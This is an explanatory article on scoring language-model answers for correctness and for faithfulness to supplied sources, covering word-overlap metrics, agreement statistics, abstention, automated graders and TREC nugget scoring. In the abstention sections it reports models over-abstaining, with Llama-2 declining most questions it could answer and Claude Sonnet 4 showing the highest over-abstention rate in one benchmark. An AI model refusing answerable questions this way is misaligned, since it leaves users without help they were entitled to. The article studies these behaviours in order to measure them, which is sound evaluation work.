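# Scoring language model answers for correctness and for faithfulness to supplied sources

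## What do correctness and faithfulness mean, and why score them separately?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to reply to whatever a user types. On its own, it answers from patterns it learned in training, which may be out of date and which a user cannot inspect. Many organisations therefore give the model documents along with the question. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system picks passages out of manuals, case files or medical articles, and the model writes an answer from them. Someone who pastes a contract into a chat window and asks about the notice period does much the same by hand. In both cases, the passages given to the model are its supplied context.

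Measuring how well such a system works requires the question, the supplied context and the model's answer. Sometimes a scorer can also compare the model's answer with a reference answer that people have accepted as right. The scorer may be a formula that counts shared words, a human reader, or a second language model instructed to grade the first, known as an automated judge. The answer can fail by being wrong, by asserting things that the documents do not support, or both.

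### The two definitions

An answer is correct if it gives the right response to the question. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023), an early study with human labels for both correctness and faithfulness, counts a response as correct if it accurately satisfies the user's need for information. For example, a model asked for the capital of Canada has to convey that it is Ottawa. An answer is faithful, or "grounded" in many papers, if the supplied context supports everything it asserts.

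Long answers often mix good and bad statements, so researchers commonly break them into claims, which are statements a reader can check one at a time. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) call a claim faithful if the retrieved passages entail it and factually true if established, verifiable knowledge supports it, so a claim can have either property without the other.

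Neither score directly measures whether an answer is true. A scorer usually tests correctness by comparing the answer with a reference answer, which can be wrong or out of date. Faithfulness depends only on the supplied documents. The annotators in *ragR* (2026), a paper on an evaluation package for the programming language R, judged whether the supplied context supported each answer and disregarded general truth. They rated relevance separately, because a true and well-supported answer may be useless. For example, "the clinic is on Mill Street" does not help a patient who asked for the opening hours. Evaluators who want to score several such attributes at once write a rubric with rules for each.

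Authors use the word "hallucination" for both failures, which blurs the distinction. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes factuality hallucinations, which conflict with world knowledge, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the prompt or the retrieved material. *HalluLens* (2025) proposes reserving "hallucination" for text that is inconsistent with the user's input or the training data. It argues that the two problems need different remedies and therefore separate benchmarks.

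### One clinic, four answers

Suppose a clinic's web page lists an opening time of 9:00, but the clinic now opens at 8:00. A patient asks an assistant when the clinic opens, and the assistant receives the page as context.

| Supplied context | Answer | Faithful? | Correct? | Where to look for the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page lists 9:00 | "It opens at 9:00." | Yes | No | The document, or the search that chose it |
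| Page lists 9:00 | "It opens at 8:00." | No | Yes | The model, which did not keep to the context |
| Corrected page lists 8:00 | "It opens at 8:00." | Yes | Yes | No fault |
| Page lists 9:00 | "It opens at 10:00." | No | No | The model, which misread or invented |

The patient who hears "9:00" arrives an hour late, although the model did what its operator wanted. A better model would not help here; somebody has to correct the page. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, note the same thing about citations: a wrong answer can carry a correct citation when the document contains false information. (Whether the model really used the passage it cites is a further question.)

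"8:00" gets the patient there on time, but nothing in the context supports it. The new hours may have been in the model's training data, or the answer may have been a guess. A reader who checks the page will find that it contradicts the answer, and a model that overrides its sources this way could also override a page that is right. As long as the page lists 9:00, no direct answer to the patient's question can be both faithful and correct. The model could answer that "the clinic's page lists 9:00", which is faithful and accurately reports the page, but a patient who relied on that time would still arrive late.

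A single score hides these differences. Suppose one system gets a fifth of its questions wrong because its source pages are out of date, and another gets a fifth wrong because the model makes things up. Both score 80% for correctness, but they need different fixes, and only the faithfulness score distinguishes them.

Models often give correct answers that their sources don't support. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by whether the context held enough information to answer them. When it did not, the leading models of that year still answered correctly 35–62% of the time. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, but the researchers attribute most of them to the models' own knowledge. Fadeeva and colleagues found a wider gap among individual claims. Of the claims that one small model wrote, 91.0% were true by the researchers'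 labels, but only 37.3% were faithful. The prompt asked for half the claims to come from the model's own knowledge, which explains part of the gap. Still, even if every supported claim was true, more than 85% of the unsupported ones must have been true as well.

Fadeeva and colleagues write the relation between the two properties as a sum:

P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true, given faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true, given unfaithful)

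A model can get a high overall correctness score by following good documents or by ignoring them and answering from memory. Memory will be of little use for questions about a firm's private files or last week's events, and the overall score doesn't show which one the model relied on.

Researchers disagree about which property matters more. Fadeeva and colleagues hold that a statement from outside the context is not a hallucination if it is true, and that catching false claims matters more for fact-checking than catching unfaithful ones. The 2023 study argues for both properties, because faithful answers build trust and let an operator change what the model tells people by changing the documents. The point about changing documents has some force for the clinic, since staff who have corrected the page need an assistant that follows it.

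### Scoring with and without a reference answer

Scoring correctness normally requires a reference answer, which costs money to write and has to be kept current. If the clinic's test set still gives the old opening time, "9:00", as the reference answer, the scorer will mark the correct new time as wrong.

An advantage of scoring faithfulness is that it requires only the context and the answer. *Deepchecks* (2026), a paper from a vendor of evaluation software, calls this kind of scoring reference-free evaluation, which also includes measures of relevance to the question. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026), a study of question answering on AI policy, scored the faithfulness of its answer-writing models on 208 questions. A language model extracted the claims from each answer and computed the percentage that could be inferred from the context. The paper overstates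 the result by describing it as a test of whether the model is truthful, since the same procedure would give a perfect score to "It opens at 9:00."

Reference-free scores also depend on how the scorer treats claims that the documents don't address. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a tool that counts a claim as faithful unless the context contradicts it. The systems scored between 0.893 and 0.902 with retrieved passages. The score rose to 0.978 without any context, because there was nothing to contradict the claims. A scorer that required the context to support each claim would have failed the answers written without context.

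The choice between absence and contradiction also complicates scoring for correctness when answers are longer than their references. In an example from the 2023 study, a model names Ottawa and adds its population. The reference answer, "Ottawa", can be used to check the capital but not the population, which the supplied passage may well cover. The study therefore scores correctness only on the part of the response that addresses the question, and leaves the additional detail to the faithfulness score.

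A scorer that confuses correctness with faithfulness will penalise good answers. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared automated labels with human ones on 900 question-and-answer pairs. Under the stricter of two rules, an answer fails if it contains any claim that the short reference does not support. Under the other, it fails only if a claim contradicts the reference or is a specific false statement. The rules give different results for a right answer with a true addition, such as "It opens at 8:00 and has step-free access" against the reference "8:00". A judge prompted in the style of the stricter rule wrongly failed 52.9% of the answers that people had accepted. When the researchers cut the elaborations out of the answers, the figure fell to 23.2%. They criticise benchmarks that are meant to measure factual correctness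 but apply the stricter rule by accident. They do not object to requiring support for every claim where a model is supposed to answer from documents.

### When the model declines to answer

If the patient asks about Sunday hours, which the page does not mention, the best reply is an abstention saying that the page does not give them. Neither score handles this reply well. It contains no answer to compare with a reference, and it makes so few claims that its faithfulness score is either perfect or undefined. A system that declined every question could therefore appear perfectly faithful without helping anyone.

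Papers have dealt with abstentions in at least three ways. The judge's prompt in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) marks "I don't know" responses as incorrect, so an honest admission scores the same as a fabrication. For short answers, Fadeeva and colleagues drop unattempted questions from the evaluation. Joren and colleagues give abstention its own label, alongside "correct" and "hallucinate", which keeps the most information.

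Even a separate label is not enough unless the scorer also knows whether the question was answerable. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests models on 700 questions that an archived copy of the wiki for the video game *Minecraft* could answer and 300 about features documented only later. It reports separately how often models acknowledge that the information is missing on the unanswerable questions and how often they attempt the answerable ones. Letting models ask for further rounds of search significantly lowered the rate of proper abstention in 30 of 40 model configurations. Average accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the drop in abstention.

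Thakur and colleagues also distinguish answers that admit the sources lack the information from answers that deny the question's premise. One model, asked about copper horse armor, replied that the game had no such item, but the armor was added after the pages were archived. The equivalent in the clinic example is answering "The clinic is closed on Sundays" when the page doesn't mention Sundays. Documents go out of date, so a missing entry is poor evidence that something doesn't exist.

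The opposite error is declining to answer when the context was sufficient. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) measures this over-abstention separately and found the highest rate, 0.259, for Claude Sonnet 4. The problem also appeared in the 2023 study, where GPT-3.5 declined 47.4% of the time when it received the right passage for a real search query, compared with 98.4% when it received an irrelevant one.

Evaluations that don't account for abstention tend to reward fluency. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), an evaluation of scientific question answering, GPT-5.5 scored highest for relevance to the question (0.756) but only 0.417 for faithfulness to the passages it cited. A pipeline that declined to answer when its passages lacked the answer scored 0.758 for faithfulness.

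### The statistics

A few common statistics measure how well automated scores match human judgement. Most of them can be illustrated with an invented example in which a person and an automated judge each label the same 100 answers as faithful or unfaithful.

| | Person: unfaithful | Person: faithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: unfaithful** | 15 | 10 |
| **Judge: faithful** | 5 | 70 |

Precision is the share of the answers the judge flagged that are unfaithful. The judge flagged 25 answers and 15 of them were unfaithful, so precision is 0.60. Recall is the share of all unfaithful answers that the judge flagged, which is 15 of 20, or 0.75. Both depend on which answers are the target. If the target is faithful answers instead, the same table gives a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.88.

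F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.67 here. It is low if either precision or recall is low, so a judge cannot get a high F1 on rare errors by flagging everything. It ignores the 70 answers that both sides passed.

Correlation suits scores on a scale. It runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the judge gives higher scores to the answers that people rate higher. The common versions for ranked data, Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ, use only the order of the scores, so a judge that scores every answer one point too high can correlate perfectly with people even though all its scores are wrong.

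Kappa corrects raw agreement for luck. In the table the judge and the person agree on 85 answers out of 100, which sounds good, but most answers are faithful and two raters who mostly say "faithful" will often coincide. The formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement to expect by chance. The judge flags 25% of answers and the person 20%. By chance they would both flag 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 of them and both pass 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60, so p_e is 0.65 and κ is 0.20 ÷ 0.35, or 0.57. A judge that passed all 100 answers without reading them would agree with the person 80% of the time and have a kappa of zero.

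The same raw agreement can give different kappas. In an example from *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025), two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces and also agree on 85% of them. Abnormal traces are more common in this example, so chance agreement is only 0.52 and kappa is 0.69. Extensions such as Fleiss' kappa handle more than two raters, and *Measuring agreement among several raters* generalises Fleiss' kappa further.

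Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can reverse which judgment looks easier. In the study by Fadeeva and colleagues, human annotators agreed on 87% of claims when they judged truth and 78% when they judged faithfulness, but kappa was slightly lower for truth (0.552) than for faithfulness (0.586). Nearly all the claims were true, so annotators would often have agreed on truth by chance.

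## How much can word overlap tell us?

One way to score an answer is to count the words it shares with a reference answer, for correctness, or with the supplied context, for faithfulness. This takes almost no computation, less than any other method, and gives the same result every time, but it ignores what the words mean in combination.

### The formulas

A scorer usually begins by normalising both texts. A common procedure, from the 2016 reading-comprehension test SQuAD, lowercases the text, deletes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and collapses extra spaces. The remaining words are the tokens.

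- Exact match = 1 if the normalised answer is identical to the normalised reference, and 0 otherwise
- Token precision = shared tokens ÷ tokens in the answer
- Token recall = shared tokens ÷ tokens in the reference
- Token F1 = the harmonic mean of token precision and token recall, by the F1 formula given earlier
- K-Precision = answer tokens that appear in the context ÷ tokens in the answer

Word-overlap scoring needs a rule for counting repeated words. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual one, which takes the smaller of each word's counts in the two texts and adds these up. If a question has several accepted references, the scorer keeps the highest score.

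Suppose a model is asked where the band One Direction are from and replies "One Direction are from London, England", while the reference is "London, England". Exact match is 0 because the two texts differ. The answer has six tokens, including both tokens in the reference, so recall is a perfect 2/2, but precision is 2/6 and F1 is 0.5.

The example comes from *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, the 2023 study by Adlakha and colleagues. In the full version, the model adds that the band is from Mullingar. The researchers accept this as correct, but the supplied passage does not mention it. F1 drops to 0.36 because the answer is longer. It would have dropped as far if the passage had supported the addition, because F1 compares the answer only with the reference.

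### Correctness: the 2023 test

Adlakha and colleagues tested these measures on Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, using questions from three datasets. Natural Questions contains real Google searches, HotpotQA requires combining at least two Wikipedia passages, and TopiOCQA contains questions asked during a conversation. The reference answers averaged about two words in the first two datasets and eleven in the third, while most of the models replied in full sentences.

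For the human labels, the researchers collected all four models' answers to 100 questions from each set, 1,200 answers in total. They chose only questions for which the search had found the right passage, so that any error was the model's. Two graduate students labelled each answer, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed 92.4% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.76.

The annotators judged 961 answers correct, but only 22% of those scored 1 on exact match. F1 did little better, passing 39% of them with a pass mark of 0.5. (The paper also gives 39% as the share of correct answers that F1 failed, but their median F1 was 0.33, so more than half must have failed.) Only one of the 239 answers that the annotators rejected scored 1 on exact match. A score of 1 was therefore very good evidence that an answer was right, but a score of 0 was weak evidence that it was wrong, since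 about three quarters of the answers that scored 0 were right.

To find out why correct answers scored badly, the researchers categorized the 448 that had an F1 of 0.3 or less. Most (60.8%) were more elaborate than the reference, such as "yes, he is member of the band" against "yes". Another 10.8% answered open-ended questions like "what was the watergate scandal?", where two good answers may share few words. Other causes included synonyms ("from India" and "Indian nationality"), numbers written in another form ("four seasons" and "4 seasons"), different levels of detail ("August 25, 1939" and "1939"), and ambiguous questions. Some references named only one of several correct items, and some answers gave one or two songs where the reference listed five or six.

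Recall fixes the largest group of errors because it doesn't penalize extra words. Its rank correlation with the human labels (Spearman's ρ, multiplied by 100) was 60.0, compared with 27.3 for exact match and 47.3 for F1. GPT-4, used as a grader, had the highest correlation, at 67.5. Recall also beat BERTScore (31.9 in its F1 form), which compares numerical representations of words in context and so can match synonyms. Every kind of measure had trouble with open-ended questions, which were also the most common source of GPT-4's errors.

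The choice of measure changed which system appeared best. The table gives the scores on Natural Questions, including those of FiD, an older type of system trained specifically on this question set.

| System | Exact match | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiD (fine-tuned) | 46.57 | 53.93 | 54.45 |
| Flan-T5 | 41.16 | 50.62 | 54.03 |
| Alpaca | 8.84 | 19.50 | 48.82 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.41 | 16.22 | 57.98 |
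| Llama-2 | 0.64 | 9.78 | 59.28 |

Llama-2 ranked last on exact match but first on recall. FiD had learned to write answers in the style of the references, which raised its exact match score. GPT-3.5 also had higher recall than FiD on all three question sets.

The collapse of the 46-point gap is convincing, but Llama-2's five-point lead is weaker evidence that it answered better. Adding words to an answer can raise its recall but never lower it, so recall favours systems that write longer answers. The human labels used to validate recall also covered only the four newer models, not FiD.

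### Why faithfulness needs a one-sided measure

An earlier measure of faithfulness, Knowledge-F1 (K-F1), computes the F1 between the answer and the passage. F1 is symmetric, so an answer loses marks for every word of the passage it leaves out, even though a faithful answer only has to stay within the passage and doesn't have to repeat all of it.

An invented example shows how badly K-F1 can misrank answers. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens and an eight-token answer uses only words from the passage. The answer's precision is 1 but its recall is 0.08, so its K-F1 is 0.15. A padded 40-token answer with ten words from elsewhere has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.30, so its K-F1 is 0.43. K-Precision drops the recall term and ranks the two correctly, with 1 for the short answer and 0.75 for the padded one.

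Adlakha and colleagues checked this on 600 further answers, for which they gave the models the passage known to contain the answer. They analysed 544 after removing cases where annotators found the passage irrelevant. Annotators judged 85.3% of these fully supported, 9% partially supported and 5.7% unsupported. K-F1 had a correlation of about −10 with these labels, meaning it tended to give slightly higher scores to less faithful answers. K-Precision reached 49.8, well ahead of GPT-3.5 as a judge (23.9) and close to GPT-4 (55.0), though even GPT-4's correlation was only moderate.

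Flan-T5 was the most faithful model on all three sets, as measured by K-Precision. It scored 94.0 on Natural Questions, compared with 65.5 for GPT-3.5. The researchers interpreted this as a trade-off, because GPT-3.5 had better recall. But some of the gap may reflect style, since a model that writes full sentences in its own words will use more words that aren't in the passage. The amount of context probably matters too. GPT-3.5's score rose to 81.5 when it received eight retrieved passages instead of the one known to be relevant, and eight passages contain many more words to match.

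### The abstention test

Word overlap is a poor measure of whether a model declines to answer when it should, so the researchers tested that separately. They told each model to reply "I don't know" if the passages did not contain the answer. They then supplied an irrelevant passage, ranked just below 1,000th in the search results, and counted the replies that contained the phrase or a synonym. They repeated the test with the right passage. Each cell gives the percentage of questions declined with the irrelevant passage, then with the right one.

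| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TopiOCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 92.0 / 24.8 | 77.1 / 1.6 | 40.8 / 7.7 |
| Alpaca | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 1.3 / 0.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 98.4 / 47.4 | 98.2 / 25.5 | 88.2 / 31.8 |
| Llama-2 | 97.8 / 57.8 | 97.7 / 61.5 | 79.1 / 52.4 |

Alpaca almost never declined to answer. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 usually declined when they should have, but Llama-2 also declined more than half of the questions it could have answered from the passage it was given. Flan-T5 best balanced answering and declining on HotpotQA, whose training questions its developers had used to train it, but did much worse on TopiOCQA, which was unfamiliar to it.

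The instruction to decline also changed the overlap scores. With ordinary search results as context, it cut GPT-3.5's recall on Natural Questions from 57.98 to 34.10 and raised its K-Precision from 81.50 to 96.27. Part of that rise came from the scoring, which treated "I don't know" as an extra passage so that abstentions counted as faithful. Llama-2's K-Precision still fell from 83.26 to 76.46. It often explained why it was declining, using words that were not in the passages.

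### Negation and changed numbers

Suppose a lease reads, "The notice period is 30 days for tenants and 60 days for landlords." A tenant asks how much notice to give, and the reference answer is "30 days".

| Answer | Correct and faithful? | Recall | K-Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The notice period for tenants is 30 days." | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "The notice period for tenants is 60 days." | No | 0.50 | 1.00 |
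| "The notice period for tenants is not 30 days." | No | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| "Renters must give thirty days' warning." | Yes | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The answer with the wrong number has perfect K-Precision because "60" appears in the lease, where it applies to landlords. The negated answer has perfect recall and loses K-Precision only for the token "not". The good paraphrase has the lowest K-Precision, and its recall is no higher than that of the answer with the wrong number. Any pass mark low enough to accept the paraphrase would also accept both wrong answers.

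Adlakha and colleagues acknowledge that recall may give a statement and its negation the same score, but reply that models tend to answer in the affirmative. They also note that a model could raise its K-Precision by copying its whole context. Changed numbers are harder to dismiss because they appeared in the study's own data. One passage gave a dragonfly's average cruising speed as 9.9 miles per hour, and GPT-3.5 reported "about 10-15 miles per hour". The researchers say the partially supported answers were generally close to the passage in wording but slightly changed some of the facts, and such changes reduce word overlap very little.

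*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares F1 with a language model's verdicts on 1,176 question-and-answer pairs. A birthday of "June 16, 1909" scored 0.67 against the reference "June 16, 1911", since two of the three tokens match. In a mathematics question, the even integers (2ℤ) scored a perfect 1.00 against the integers modulo 2 (ℤ₂), although they are different objects. The population figure "56,000" scored 0 against "56000", and "Second" scored 0 against "2". Deleting the comma would have made the population figures match, so some of these results depend on small details of the normalisation.

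### Where overlap is still in use

Researchers still use these measures, even though the models that exposed their faults have been superseded. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) counted the metrics in 582 peer-reviewed papers published since autumn 2022. Traditional metrics still dominated, although model judges were becoming more common. The survey attributes the dominance of traditional metrics to their simplicity and to the difficulty of keeping a judge's version and prompt the same across studies.

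Word-overlap scores still agree poorly with human judgement on answers from later models. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, collected human labels for 1,288 answers from eight models. The average correlation with those labels was 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for F1, compared with 0.85 for the best model judge. None of Llama 3.1 70B's answers in the sample exactly matched its reference, though the difference could be as small as "93.5%" versus "93.5".

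F1 is also very sensitive to the prompt. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini with three answering prompts on the same questions about long conversations. The model's F1 was 18.7 with one prompt, 36.1 with another, and 52.9 with a third that asked for terse answers. The paper attributes the whole difference to the length of the answers. Two systems compared on F1 therefore need at least the same answering prompt.

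Some competitions still rank systems by overlap. Xie, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of FinMMEval 2026 Task 2*, describe a financial question-answering contest that used ROUGE-1 F1, which is essentially token F1. The winner scored 31.18%, and less than a percentage point separated the top four of the twelve entries. If the organisers had ranked by recall instead, the winner would have come fourth and the fourth-placed team eighth. Xie and colleagues state that overlap is not a proxy for factual correctness and recommend adding factuality checks.

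Other evaluations combine overlap with different measures. *MTRAG* (2025), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, combines ROUGE-L, which looks for words in the same order as in the reference, with versions of recall and K-Precision that compare numerical representations of words instead of their spelling. People's overall ratings were 3.6 out of 4 for GPT-4o's answers and 3.8 for the human-written references, but the combined scores were 0.46 and 0.87. The references had an unfair advantage because the formula compared them with themselves. A separate model first identifies "I don't know" replies, since their wording may not match the context even when declining is right. IBM's *MTRAGEval*, a competition at the SemEval 2026 workshop, ranks answer-writing systems by the harmonic mean of this score and two scores from model judges.

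Developers also use overlap to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and a numerical reward steers it towards the better ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares an exact-match reward, which gives credit only when the answer is exactly right, with token F1, which gives partial credit. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also uses word-level F1 as a reward. Partial credit gives the model more to learn from, but F1 also gives 0.67 to a birthday with the wrong year. Wan and colleagues trained substantially better search agents when they replaced F1 with a language model's judgement of each answer. A model closely related to that judge graded the final test, which could have favoured the new reward, but a reward from another company's model worked about as well.

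Word overlap is safer as a check on another scoring method. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a study of whether a hint of the answer's first token helps models recall facts, relied mainly on a model judge and then rescored the stored answers with exact match and F1. Exact match gave lower scores than the judge because it rejected correct answers with extra words. Still, the hint raised exact match by 9.5 to 25.6 percentage points and improved F1 for every model, so the benefit did not depend on using a model judge.

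## How do automated graders decide whether an answer is correct?

Many recent benchmarks use a language model to score correctness because it can compare the meaning of an answer with that of a reference answer, which word counting cannot do. Researchers often call this model a grader. It usually returns a single label for a short answer and checks a list of facts one by one for a long answer.

### Grading a short answer

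FACTS Parametric is a set of 2,104 short factual questions that models must answer without documents or a search engine. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes its grader, which adapts a scheme that Wei and colleagues published in 2024. The grader is given instructions with examples, the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and it assigns the model's answer one of four labels.

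One published question is "kevin abstract hometown", and its reference answer is "Corpus Christi, Texas". The table shows how the labels might apply to four invented answers.

| Model's answer | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "He grew up in Corpus Christi." | Correct | It names the same city |
| "Houston, Texas" | Incorrect | It names a different city |
| "I don't know where he is from." | Not attempted | It gives no answer |
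| "The Gulf Coast of Texas" | Unknown | It fits the reference but is vaguer |

Exact match would give the first answer 0. Cheng and colleagues added "unknown" for cases where the grader cannot tell whether the answer and the reference agree. They found that this improved an already very accurate grader, presumably because the grader no longer has to guess.

A model can grade the same answer differently each time, so the researchers collect three grades from Gemini 2.5 Pro for each answer and average them. An answer graded "correct" twice and "incorrect" once counts as two-thirds correct. Averaging reduces random variation, but it doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake all three times. The researchers also tried collecting one grade from each of three different models. This panel ranked the tested models in the same order, so the researchers kept Gemini as the only grader, which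 was simpler.

A grader also needs a rule for how close an answer must be to the reference. The FACTS reference for the boiling point of triphosgene is 206 °C, with a note that 203–206 is acceptable. Without the note, the grader would have to decide for itself whether 204 is right. In *LIT-RAGBench*, some models answered "500 MB" where the reference was "0.5 GB", and the grader marked them wrong. The two amounts are equal, but the question had asked for gigabytes. A clear rule in the prompt would settle whether to accept such answers, although some graders override a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training.

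*LIT-RAGBench* had to count unnecessary refusals separately because its grader gives only a 1 or a 0. A grader with a "not attempted" label records them during grading.

### Accuracy, attempted accuracy and hedging

Cheng and colleagues calculate four figures from the labels:

- Accuracy = correct answers ÷ all questions
- Hedging rate = questions not attempted ÷ all questions
- Attempted accuracy = correct answers ÷ questions attempted
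- F1 = the harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy

These measures can rank the same models differently. The scores below are from December 2025. Newer models have since overtaken these four, but the scores still illustrate how the measures behave.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Hedging rate (%) | Attempted accuracy (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57.0 | 1.9 | 58.2 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 13.3 | 64.3 | 59.7 |
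| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6 | 5.1 | 32.3 | 31.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.6 | 49.6 | 24.2 |

o3 beat GPT-5 on accuracy but lost on attempted accuracy and F1. It attempted almost every question, which earned it slightly more correct answers and many more wrong ones. Subtracting the correct and unattempted shares from 100% leaves 41.1% for o3 and 31.0% for GPT-5, nearly all of which will be wrong answers. So o3 was right on 1.3% more of the questions and wrong on about 10% more. Someone who thinks a wrong answer does at least an eighth as much harm as a right answer does good should prefer GPT-5.

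GPT-5 mini is a more extreme case. It declined to answer two thirds of the questions and ranked fourteenth of fifteen models on accuracy, but seventh on attempted accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost twice the accuracy of GPT-5 mini but a much lower attempted accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the higher F1 of the two, whereas between o3 and GPT-5, the more cautious model had the higher F1.

Cheng and colleagues point out that the best way to maximise accuracy is to guess whenever in doubt, since a wrong answer is penalised no more than declining to answer. With attempted accuracy, however, a model could score 100% by answering only the question it is surest of.

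F1 is a compromise, but it still rewards a good deal of guessing. If *c* is the share of all questions answered correctly and *a* is the share attempted, the formula simplifies to

F1 = 2*c* ÷ (1 + *a*)

Each additional attempt raises *a*, but it raises *c* only if the answer is right. The attempt increases the expected F1 whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 0.60 can therefore raise its expected F1 by answering any question it has a better than 30% chance of getting right, even though most answers at that level of confidence would be wrong.

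The same trade-off appears in FACTS Search, where models can use a web search tool. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall accuracy (83.8%). Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy on the questions it attempted (89.7%), but it declined 22.2% of the questions, and its overall accuracy was 69.8%. Reporting the hedging rate next to either figure lets readers see whether a model got its score by attempting most questions or by declining many. All the FACTS questions have answers, so declining one is always a missed opportunity, whereas declining can be correct when supplied documents may lack the answer.

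### Grading a long answer by required facts

A single label is too coarse for an answer of several paragraphs, which may be right on some points, wrong on others and leave out some of what the reader needed. An alternative is to measure completeness by listing the facts a good answer should contain and counting how many appear.

The best-documented version comes from TREC, an annual series of evaluations for which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides human assessors. TREC calls the facts "nuggets" and has used them since 2003. Its RAG track, which began in 2024, asks systems to answer open-ended questions from a large collection of web pages in at most 400 words. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe how language models can do the work that assessors used to do by hand:

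1. A model selects the documents that are at least related to the question.
2. GPT-4o reads these documents and builds up a list of up to 30 nuggets, each no longer than twelve words.
3. GPT-4o marks each nugget as vital, if a good answer must contain it, or okay, if it is worth including but not essential. The 20 most important nuggets stay on the list.
4. GPT-4o compares a system's answer with the list and labels each nugget "support", "partial support" or "not support".

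"Support" here means that the answer contains the nugget, not that the documents support the answer, so the label does not measure faithfulness.

Pradeep and colleagues illustrate the method with the search query "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade". The table lists five of the nuggets, paraphrased, with their labels for one system's answer.

| Nugget | Importance | Label |
|---|---|---|
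| Rulers seized people and sold them to European traders | Vital | Support |
| They went to war to take more captives | Vital | Not support |
| They accepted guns as payment | Vital | Partial support |
| The trade could not have grown so large without them | Vital | Support |
| Slavery within Africa grew as a result | Okay | Partial support |

The track's main score is the number of fully supported vital nuggets divided by the total number of vital nuggets. Partial support gets no credit, and okay nuggets are left out of both counts. If these five nuggets were the whole list, the answer would score 2 ÷ 4, or 0.50.

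The score measures only recall, so false statements don't lower it. An answer could contain every vital nugget along with three invented facts and still score 1. The 400-word limit restricts padding, but catching errors requires a separate check.

Cheng and colleagues include such a check in FACTS Multimodal, which asks questions about images. Human annotators list essential and non-essential facts for each question. A judge decides whether the answer covers the essential facts and, separately, whether it contradicts any fact on the list, common knowledge or the image. An answer counts as accurate only if it passes both tests. In one example, a model's description of a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it said the artist's signature was in white on the mural, when it was in black below the mural.

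Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than GPT-5 on the coverage test (67.7% to 59.9%) but lower on the test for avoiding contradictions (58.8% to 64.7%). Their combined scores alone, 46.9% for one and 44.1% for the other, would not have shown this difference. Human annotators agreed with the judge only 63.4% of the time when it reported a contradiction.

### How well automatic nugget scores match human ones

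Writing nuggets by hand took NIST assessors about two and a half hours per question, and editing a list drafted by a model took about one hour. Full automation would save nearly all of this time, so Pradeep and colleagues tested how much accuracy would be lost. They compared automatic and human scores for 45 sets of submitted answers, called runs, on 56 questions.

Fully automatic scores and human scores ranked whole runs similarly. Kendall's τ between them was 0.887 on 36 questions where assessors edited nuggets drafted by a model and matched them to the answers by hand. It was 0.727 on the other 20 questions, where assessors wrote the nuggets from scratch. The smaller number of questions may explain part of the drop, since τ was also lower (0.826) on a 20-question subset of the first group. Assessors who start from a model's draft may also end up with a list that resembles it, which would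 make the automatic scores look more accurate than they are.

The rankings agreed much less on individual questions. The average τ was 0.490 with edited nuggets, and it rose to 0.662 when the automatic grader used the assessors' edited list and only had to match nuggets to answers. This division of labour makes sense because a list needs editing only once per question, while matching has to be repeated for every answer. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that their method is good enough to compare systems but not to find out what went wrong in a particular answer.

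The 2025 track replaced short queries with requests of two or three sentences. One asked about the societal impact of sport, including athletes' pay, inclusion, cultural influence and business, and about changes in equipment and training. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the 22 requests that NIST assessors judged. Agreement on the vital score was weakest when models did everything, improved when people chose the relevant documents, and was strongest when people also edited the nuggets and a model only did the matching.

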